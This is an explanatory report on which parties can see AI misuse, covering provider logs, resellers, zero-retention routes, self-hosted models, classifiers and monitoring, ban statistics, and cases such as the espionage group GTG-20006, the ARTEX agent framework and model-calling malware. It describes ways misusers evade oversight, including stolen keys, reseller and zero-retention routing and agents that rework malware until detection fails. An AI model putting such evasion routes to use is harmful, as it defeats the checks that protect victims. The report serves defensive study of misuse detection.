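# Who can see AI misuse: the dependence on a few companies' logs and telemetry

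## What each party can see when someone misuses an AI model

Most people who use a large AI model do so through a website or an app, which sends their text to a company's data centre and returns the answer. The company can keep a copy of both. If the user was writing a fraudulent letter or planning to break into a network, that record is often the most direct evidence that AI played a part, and it may be the only copy outside the user's own devices.

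Misuse here means that a person or group uses an AI model to cause harm or prepare to cause it. It excludes cases in which a model does damage that nobody asked for. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction between "misuse" and "autonomous misbehavior".

Evidence of misuse comes from several places, including model-side logs. These are the records of a model provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own or rented computers and lets others use it. They cover prompts (what the user typed), outputs, the model's calls to outside tools, and account details. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, tells developers that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses, and the results of classifiers, which are automated systems that score a conversation or account for signs of prohibited use.

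Telemetry is data that devices, networks, email systems, sign-in pages and cloud services collect automatically. A mail company's telemetry might show that one address sent ten thousand near-identical messages in an hour, but it rarely shows what tool wrote them.

A trace is evidence of AI use found outside the model provider, such as a prompt left in malware. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of threat intelligence, gives the example of LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model during an attack to generate new code. Someone who reverse-engineers the file can find those queries without the provider's help.

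### Seeing, detecting, attributing, disclosing

Seeing misuse, where a record of it exists, is different from detecting it, where someone notices the record. A record can sit on a server until its deletion date without anyone looking at it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. The conversations ran through OpenAI's service, but the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp.

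Attribution, or learning who was responsible, can fail even after detection succeeds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who drafted a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon with Claude. Anthropic banned the account and judged that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but could not identify which one.

The audience for a disclosure varies. Anthropic published what happened in its cases of worrying biological research but did not name the institutions, countries or biological agents. Details of how one group of dating apps evaded app-store review went directly to Apple and Google. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short outline of how the company's investigators work, lists detection, attribution and sharing as separate steps, with attribution only "where the evidence allows" and sharing only "when relevant".

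### One request, four set-ups

In this hypothetical example, a fraudster wants a telephone script for a caller who will pose as a bank's security department and persuade a retired customer to move savings to a "safe account". Real requests like this are fairly common. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports bans on fraud networks, likely based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. In every version of the example, the fraud involves a call, a follow-up email and a transfer of money, and only how the fraudster gets access to the model changes.

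If the fraudster uses a consumer chatbot, the provider has the request, every revision of the script and the finished version, along with whatever information the fraudster gave to open the account. A classifier may flag the conversation, but the provider cannot hear the telephone call or see the victim's bank account. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI could read scammers' remarks about individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but it could not verify the losses. It estimated from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

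The fraudster might instead sign up for a writing app whose owner has bought access to another company's model through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model. The app's owner is then a reseller, meaning any intermediary, lawful or not, that sells access to another company's model. The provider receives the text that the app forwards and files it under the reseller's account, while the fraudster's email address and payment details stay with the reseller. A single account can therefore contain many people's requests. Anthropic traced one grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

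The provider may also lack the context it needs to recognize a request as harmful. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic held the messages, about 2.36 million of them, but the instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and by Anthropic's account the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

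Criminals also steal API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model, and the provider's log then points to the key's rightful owner. An app's name doesn't always show which company has the log, either. Anthropic describes a fraudulent reseller that sold "Claude" access but secretly sent the traffic to a different model. It also reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot sent its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. In either case, an investigator who relied on the brand name would ask the wrong company for the logs.

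The third route is a business account with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI grants it only on approval, so the fraudster would more plausibly be an employee or customer of an approved business, or a thief with its key. The provider would not keep the script, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated checks still examine each interaction as it happens and that the company keeps account, billing and usage data. It also previews a system that looks for patterns across interactions and gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's comparable scheme puts the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends the flags to the customer, so the business holds the record instead of the provider.

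Anthropic investigated a platform that had routed its users' requests through a zero-retention service to hide their content. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

In the last set-up, the fraudster downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run, and uses it on a home computer. This is called self-hosting, and it leaves no provider log because no provider is involved. Any surviving copy of the request is on the fraudster's machine. In some operations, a provider can see only part of the activity. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor roughly 25 million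 SIM cards. The finished platform uses local models on the service's premises. Anthropic could see the engineering work, but banning the consultant's account had no effect on the deployed system.

Cloud hosts, the companies that rent out computers, can appear in any of the four. The dating-app studio ran its servers on Google Cloud. Some hosts also sell access to other companies' models, and the host may then hold the log. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the rules for Amazon's service. For two recent Claude models, AWS by default keeps all traffic for a limited period, and its own staff may review what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. In either case, AWS does not share the stored prompts and outputs with the model's developer.

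The table sets out what each party could see of the invented fraud. It describes typical arrangements, and individual products differ.

| Party | Consumer chatbot | Reseller's app on an API | Business account with zero data retention | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Request, script, account details, classifier results | Request as the app forwards it, under the reseller's account | Content only during processing; afterwards account and usage data, perhaps an alert | Nothing |
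| Reseller | Not involved | The fraudster's app account and payment; the request, if the app keeps it | Not involved, unless the business itself resells access | Not involved |
| Cloud host | Usually nothing about this user | The app's hosting account; prompts too, if the host serves the model | The business's hosting account; any logs there may be encrypted under the business's keys | Rental account, payment and machine use, if the fraudster rents; otherwise nothing |
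| Network or email company | The follow-up email, its sender and links; call or connection data | The same | The same | The same |
| Victim | The call, the email, the transfer | The same | The same | The same |
| Police | The victim's report; provider records, if the provider shares them or the law compels it | The victim's report; records split between provider and reseller | The victim's report; account data; content only if the business kept it | The victim's report; the request only on a seized or rented machine |

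The rows for the email company and the victim are the same in every column because the fraud looks the same to them however the script was written. They are well placed to notice a crime, but it is hard for them to tell whether AI was involved. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* identifies the same difficulty in hacking cases, where the people who examine a compromised system must work out from leftover files and activity logs whether a model took part. Many incidents are never examined that closely.

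What police can see depends almost entirely on other people's choices. An investigation normally starts with a report, and the same essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. A victim who does report can describe the caller and the transfer, but will rarely know which model, app or account was used.

### Who holds which records in late 2026

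Among model providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the ones whose records appear most often in public accounts of misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic see what people ask their models to do, but much less of what happens next on a victim's computer or phone. They can still see activity in places where outsiders have had little access. Governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and learned of a test firing because the group came back within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. The company expects providers to keep gaining knowledge of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It has an interest in saying so, but the Yemeni case is a fair example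 of such knowledge.

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company with wide telemetry. In October 2025, its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* reported more than 100 trillion security signals a day, including 5 billion emails screened for malware and phishing and 38 million analysed warnings about risky sign-ins. Google has comparable telemetry from Gmail, Android and its cloud business, and Amazon has it from its cloud. Specialist security companies have narrower but still global views. CrowdStrike has software on its customers' computers, and Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites.

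Several firms have both kinds of record. Google runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a company that organisations call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's casework, Gemini and the group's own research. An analyst in the group can, in principle, compare malware from a victim's network with the conversation in which someone asked for it. Microsoft has its Copilot assistants and, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, offers Claude through its Foundry service, as Amazon does through Bedrock. Meta owns WhatsApp and runs its own AI models. Contracts and privacy rules can, however, limit how far staff at these companies may combine the two kinds of record.

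Companies with many users get such views because offenders repeat themselves. The hypothetical fraudster will call hundreds of people and email them the same link. Each victim sees one email, but a company that handles mail for a large share of them sees the link arrive repeatedly and can connect it to a sign-in from the same server the day before. In its annual security report, Microsoft (2026) attributes its "vantage point" to billions of users and millions of organisations, and argues that some attacks stay invisible until an analyst compares signals from devices, sign-ins, email and networks.

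A single conversation with a model may not reveal misuse. A request for a polite script about moving savings could come from a bank's training department, but that explanation is very unlikely if forty accounts ask for variants of it in six languages and pay with the same card. Anthropic says it stores data over time because the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, and a check that examines each exchange alone and then discards it will miss the connection. But even the largest provider can compare only the accounts on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some operators use different models at different stages of their work.

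## Records kept by the companies that run the models

A large model provider handles far more text than its staff could read. Anthropic's classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Software therefore does almost all the reading, and employees usually look at an account only after a program or an outsider has flagged it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described in general terms how they identify accounts to ban from this text.

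### From a message to a flag

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has instructed or trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. If one flags a request as a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Anthropic checks for images of child sexual abuse more simply, by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with databases of known material.

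Some newer classifiers read the model's internal activity as well as its words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes detectors that monitor this activity while the model writes an answer and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a Google team added detectors of this type, called probes, to the Gemini models that customers use.

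Checks that run during a conversation have to be quick and use little compute. One of Anthropic's safeguards plans adds more powerful classifiers that run afterwards and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The same plan exempts some users from the real-time restrictions.

Harm that only shows up across many exchanges requires another method. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (early 2025), gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Anthropic built the paper's method for Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model first condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens. In a second pass, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes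 a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm rating and references to particular exchanges so that a reviewer can check them.

The method flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its list of harms did not include them. Anthropic staff compared the summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues found the user-level reports harder to grade because they contain more inference.

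Account data is another signal of misuse. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in activity and tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. *Building safeguards for Claude* doesn't mention payment data. A company that bills its customers holds some, but it is unclear how much a card shared between accounts counts towards a ban.

The companies also get leads from outside their own records. Anthropic lists intelligence partners and open sources among its ways of finding misuse, and its investigators watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. OpenAI also accepts reports from users, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). A good tip is more useful than another suspicious prompt because it often starts from harm that someone has already noticed, as WhatsApp's tip about the Cambodian scam network did.

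### From a flag to a ban

Flags on ChatGPT usually lead to a warning or a blocked reply. OpenAI bans accounts only "in a very limited set of circumstances", according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. As an intermediate step, the GPT-6 Astra model can apply stricter limits to users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

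When a flag reaches a human reviewer, the reviewer reads the exchange, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on. OpenAI looks more deeply into a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, and it notifies the police if it judges a risk to other people to be imminent and credible. That description mainly concerns violence. For hacking groups and influence networks, OpenAI focuses more on patterns of behaviour than on isolated exchanges.

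Attribution often rests on small clues. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. Their operators wrote prompts in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. They also worked mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. A careful operator could fake such clues, but many operators aren't careful. For example, some workers in a Cambodian romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

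A user's approximate location doesn't identify their employer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of users who repeatedly used terms that suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, they worked for.

A ban may cover the account, the same user's other accounts and attempts to open new ones. Bans are harder to enforce when the user reaches the model through a business customer. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises such customers to give each of their users an ID, so that they can find the person who broke the rules. Stolen keys and resellers also make enforcement harder.

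Companies then use investigators' findings to update their classifiers, policies and product safeguards. Tighter safeguards also hinder harmless users. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledges that this creates friction for legitimate work, and lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

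Ban totals are a poor measure of serious misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists sign-ups from unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service among the reasons for a ban. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the following six months, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The last increase is nearly eightfold, but growth in users, waves of automated sign-ups or better detection could all raise the count without any rise in crime.

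Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, which suggests that mistakes are fairly common among the bans that people appeal. But the appeals amounted to only 3.5% of the bans in that period. Users who didn't appeal may have known the ban was justified, or may just have opened an account elsewhere.

### Why most flags are wrong

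Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, that 100 of them run serious misuse operations, and that the classifier flags 95% of those 100 and 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 offenders and 9,999 other accounts, so only 0.94% of its flags would be right. An employee who spent half an hour on each flagged account would need about 5,000 hours to check them all, and would find an offender roughly once every 53 hours.

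A second check of the same quality helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. It keeps 95% of the 95 true flags, or about 90, and only 1% of the 9,999 false ones, or about 100. Nearly half of the remaining flags are then correct, but the second check misses five more operations.

In practice, the two checks are probably not independent. They usually run on the same conversation and may use closely related models. The harmless accounts that the first check flags belong disproportionately to people such as security testers, toxicologists and crime novelists, whose requests look like an offender's, so the second check will probably flag many of them too. An offender who disguises a request well enough to get past one model may also get past the other. The last row of the table assumes that the second check repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms.

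| Invented example | Operations flagged, of 100 | Harmless accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check, fully independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Second check that repeats 30% of the false alarms | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% |

Real error rates can be lower than 1%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version of a filter against jailbreaks raised refusals by 0.38%. That figure measures refused requests rather than flagged accounts, but an error rate of 0.38% among 999,900 harmless accounts would still produce about 3,800 false flags. The chance of a false flag also grows with each message a person sends. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, at random, a person who sent 100 messages would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag.

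Providers can reduce the number of users they wrongly identify as malicious by combining different kinds of evidence. A victim's report or a server address from another company's investigation can also be wrong, but rarely for the same reason that a classifier misreads a novelist's dialogue. In the invented example, automatic bans on the first flag would punish about 105 harmless users for every real operation, which helps explain why providers answer so many flags with a warning.

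### The 832 banned accounts

Researchers with access to a provider's records can study what offenders ask for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them from those Anthropic investigated and banned that year because the records held enough detail to classify what each user had done.

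Anthropic summarised each account's activity. The researchers extracted the actions from each summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue that sorts hundreds of attackers' techniques under 14 broad aims. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 aims. Guru and colleagues don't say whether people or models wrote the summaries, and they report no test of how accurately these observations reflect the original conversations.

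They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. A user who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero, whereas adding the factors still gives that user a positive score. Adding them also means that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

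The accounts mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used it to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, and 84.4% sought help avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The median account used 16 techniques, and 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Technical skill and the number of techniques each correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28 and 0.27, respectively).

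The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a parallel shift in what people asked for, toward work that implies the attacker is already inside a network, which makes a real rise in risk plausible. But they also conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. The sample can't establish that, because it contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe well, with no count of those it missed.

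The 54 accounts that moved through victims' networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues say they gave this kind of activity the highest risk weight in their scoring, so part of the gap may come from how they built the score.

The study also discusses a limit of the catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, which had no entry for AI agents that link the stages of an attack and make decisions along the way with little human direction. This behaviour set apart a state-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The campaign got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Anthropic has since started to develop detection signals for such behaviour and is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE.

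### A Russian espionage operation

Totals like these don't show what a detailed log can add to an investigation. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a group it calls GTG-20006, which used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and other European government bodies, drone manufacturers and people connected to US foreign policy. One operator spoke Russian. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

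A victim of the group might eventually find malware on a computer, or notice that someone had copied a mailbox. Anthropic could see that the group had set up AI agents that checked whether security products recognised its malware and reworked the malware until they no longer did. It could also see that the human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. A security company that collected successive versions of the malware might have suspected automation, but would have struggled to tell from the files how little the humans were doing.

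The records also let Anthropic identify more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. An organisation that the group had only discussed would have found nothing on its own systems. The records connected thefts that could easily have looked unrelated, including those of the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

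The group also spent several days studying the stolen software of a drone's vision system, and worked out the system's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The manufacturer could have learned from its own systems which files were taken, but not what the group had learned from them, which is arguably what it most needed to know.

This operation was also partly visible outside the model-side logs. In July 2026, Microsoft had already described the part that reached people through hotel internet services. The details of how humans and AI divided the work, and how the stolen data was used, appear to have come from Anthropic's records. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic published its account of the conversations, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic also chose the case because it was notable, and warns that its published cases "aren't typical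 misuse".

### What the logs leave out

GTG-20006 left little doubt about its purpose, but many users' intentions are harder to judge. A security tester and an attacker can send the same request, and either can lie about the reason. Guru and colleagues describe a beginner who experiments with a programming agent and accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. The log would contain a dangerous tool but no malicious plan. Anthropic handles part of this problem by sending riskier security work through a verification programme for defenders, which amounts to looking for evidence of intent outside the conversation.

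The log records what happened after the model's answer only if the user comes back and mentions it, as with the Yemeni rocket test. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. If the user had edited those reports in an ordinary word processor, OpenAI's records would have contained only the refusal, and it would have been easy to count the case as a success.

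Scammers' messages are weak evidence of how much they took, since scam workers may exaggerate to please their supervisors. Outside evidence sometimes helps. In one case, accounts posed as law firms that recovered money for fraud victims, and public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms confirmed that the scam had reached the outside world, though not how much money it had taken.

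The evidence that model companies lack about influence campaigns is on social media. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the text, and nobody could have predicted the difference in views from the prompts.

A provider's logs also cover only its own service. The Chinese campaign, for instance, used locally run models, according to its status reports. In the June 2026 case, OpenAI linked one of its banned groups to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. OpenAI made the link from the way the accounts behaved on X. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a search of OpenAI's logs for the posts would have found nothing.

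The largest gap is misuse that nobody flagged. Sumers and colleagues explain that having people read unflagged traffic is impractical at this scale and raises privacy concerns. Random checks would also find little. In the invented example with 100 operations among a million accounts, a provider that examined 10,000 accounts at random would expect to find one operation and would have a 37% chance of finding none. The same amount of work on the classifier's flags would find about 95. A sensible provider would therefore assign its staff to the flags, but it would then never learn how many operations its classifier had missed. A real provider can estimate the example's 95% detection rate on test cases but can't observe it directly among its users.

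Automated sampling can give companies some information about misuse. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and had software grade its replies. The conversations came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. This method counts bad replies, so it can miss misuse in which the reply looks acceptable, such as a polite letter written for a fraudster. OpenAI also cautions that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

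### Outside tests of the monitoring

If a provider can't fully measure how much misuse it misses, the obvious substitute would be an independent test with known examples. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built such a test, called BELLS, in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. It contains 990 prompts without jailbreaks, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and more than 5,000 versions that use jailbreak techniques. They ran it on five specialised monitoring products and on general models, which they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful.

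The general models did better overall. GPT-4 caught 86.8% of direct harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, both worse rates than those of the classifier in the invented example. Some specialised products missed almost every plainly worded harmful question in certain categories, apparently because they screened for the surface patterns of known jailbreaks. Models also answered prompts they had classed as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large.

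These results don't show how well OpenAI, Anthropic or Google monitor their users. Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the main AI companies' in-house systems, and wrote that there were no public evaluations of those systems. BELLS tests single prompts, while the providers increasingly rely on patterns across conversations and accounts. The models in BELLS are now old, and current ones would very likely score higher.

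The outside testing that providers have described mostly shows whether a determined attacker can get a forbidden answer. In work published in February 2025, Anthropic had people attack a prototype of its jailbreak filter for thousands of hours, and in 2026 OpenAI used external testers on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. These tests don't show what share of fraud networks the company finds, or how many innocent users its investigators look into. The jailbreak scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are also limited, because they measure the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in public use.

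Outsiders can test the public-facing parts of the process. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reporting harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form for EU users. The response rate was poor for this one channel of outside tips, but the test concerned harmful answers to a child and provides no evidence about the classifiers.

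Some of this may change under EU law. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the resulting duties, which include independent audits, apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties cover the search function, but that it is unsettled how far they extend to the ordinary chat. Most of the misuse described here took place in the ordinary chat.

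## Traces of AI use found outside the model

An investigator who can't see a provider's logs has to work with other evidence, such as network traffic, a victim's computers, malware, or files that the attackers left on their own machines. This evidence often shows that attackers used AI, but is much less likely to show which model they used or what they asked it to do.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates provider logs as the clearest evidence, but predicts that both logs and other sources will reveal less about skilled attackers. Attackers may stop using hosted models, they may say less in public, and AI may get better at hiding its traces. Cases from 2026 support some of this, but also suggest that a few outside sources are better than the essay implies.

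| Source | What it can show | What it usually misses | Who holds it | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and internet scans | Speed and scale of attacks; tools with a known fingerprint | The model; preparation before the attack | Large platform companies, security companies, scanning firms | Collection will; fingerprints are easy to change |
| Victims' systems | How attackers got in and what they took | Planning; the model behind the tool | The victim and its investigators | Yes, but AI use will probably be harder to recognise |
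| Malware | Calls to a model; signs of AI-written code | The model, unless the code calls one | Anyone with a sample | Calls to hosted models, probably; clues from style, probably not |
| Attackers' own machines | Prompts, tool use and results, sometimes across several models | Careful attackers | Whoever gains access | Only while attackers make mistakes |
| Criminal forums | Prices, demand and opinions | Skilled groups; specific attacks | Anyone who can get in | Uncertain, as talk may move to private channels |
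| Decoys | A full record of an attack on the decoy | Attackers who choose their targets carefully | Whoever runs the decoy | Probably, unless agents learn to avoid them |

### Telemetry and internet scans

In its 2026 security report, Microsoft says it processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day, up from more than 100 trillion in the 2025 edition. Between the two editions, the number of risky sign-ins it analysed fell from 38 million to 31 million a day, and the number of new malware files it blocked rose only slightly, from about 4.5 million to 4.7 million, so the increase in signals doesn't mean that attacks rose by the same proportion.

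In a November summary of the report, Microsoft (2026) concludes from its data that the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions. It also notes that the security company Sysdig documented the first automated ransomware attack in early July 2026, and that Microsoft has seen similar intrusions. The report covers the year to June 2026, so "low" may already be out of date. Any such estimate is also a minimum, because analysts can count only the AI-run attacks they recognise.

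Much of the recent evidence concerns ARTEX, a free hacking framework that appeared in July 2026. A user writes a goal in plain language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which can set off alarms, but its speed leaves defenders little time to respond.

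The FBI's December 5 notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists signs that an AI agent is behind an attack, including fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords. Speed alone is weak evidence because ordinary scanning programs are fast too. But a simple program usually works through a fixed list, while an agent may try something different seconds after getting an error message.

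Some attackers are easier to recognise by their user agent, a short label that software normally sends when it contacts a website. ARTEX traffic sometimes includes labels such as "artex-auth-pentest". The FBI warns that attackers may change or fake these labels, so they will mostly help identify attackers who haven't done so.

Researchers can also search the internet for the attackers' tools. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that Censys, which scans the public internet, had found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX control panels in early November. A month later, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427, counted by IP address. About 90% of them had first appeared after October 8, when the developer removed the original code from the code-sharing site GitHub.

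Defenders can study such tools because developers release them openly, but *How Durable* questions whether developers will keep doing so. In this case the developer's change of mind made little difference, because copies had already spread and scanners could still find machines running them. But these scans show only that someone installed ARTEX. The owner may be a security tester with permission, and a panel behind a firewall won't appear at all. A count of IP addresses can also include the same machine twice if its address changes.

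### The attack on the European Commission

On October 22, 2026, the European Commission detected the first signs of an attack that reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. On November 19, spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The EU had not previously reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to an Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle (*AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms*, 2026).

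Regnier didn't name the tool, but an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, had identified it as ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). KBY Technologies' *European Commission Cyberattack* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register, offers some support for this. CERT-EU had warned on November 5 that it had seen what it believed were ARTEX-assisted attacks on organisations it protects. The Commission later confirmed that the attackers had stolen personal data and that its online learning platform, EU Academy, was among the compromised systems.

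As of early December, nobody appears to have publicly named the model. Even if CERT-EU is right about ARTEX, that doesn't identify the model, because ARTEX has no model of its own. According to the FBI, users can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi.

The question probably can't be answered from the Commission's own records either. The attackers' copy of ARTEX would have exchanged messages with a model and then sent commands to the Commission's systems. Those systems could record the commands but not the messages, which would have passed between the attackers' server and whichever computer ran the model.

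To identify the model, someone would have had to examine the attackers' server or a provider's logs. The server should contain the settings that connect ARTEX to a model. Investigators might reach it through its hosting company, by seizing it, or because the attackers left it exposed. This approach has worked in other cases. The FBI cites an analysis of attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, in which Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. DeepSeek is therefore a reasonable guess for the Commission attack, though it is based entirely on what other attackers did.

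The providers could search their logs for the Commission's web addresses in the weeks around October 22. But the six model families come from companies in the United States and China, and an EU body probably could not get all of them to search. Even if they all did, they might identify only a reseller, or find nothing if the attackers hosted the model themselves.

CERT-EU may know more than it has published. The investigation is still open, and Regnier defended the delay in disclosing the attack by saying that publicity can weaken defensive measures. But naming the model would help other potential victims. If it was a hosted model, the provider could close the attackers' account and check which other organisations they had discussed, as Anthropic did with the Russian espionage group.

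### Malware, and what Google can add to it

Like LAMEHUG, PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET first identified, calls a model while it runs. It sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which returns instructions on where to tap. The program's code contains the model's name and part of the prompt, so anyone with a copy can tell which model it was built to use. Such evidence should last as long as malware relies on hosted models, but it may not help stop the malware, because PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini access keys remotely.

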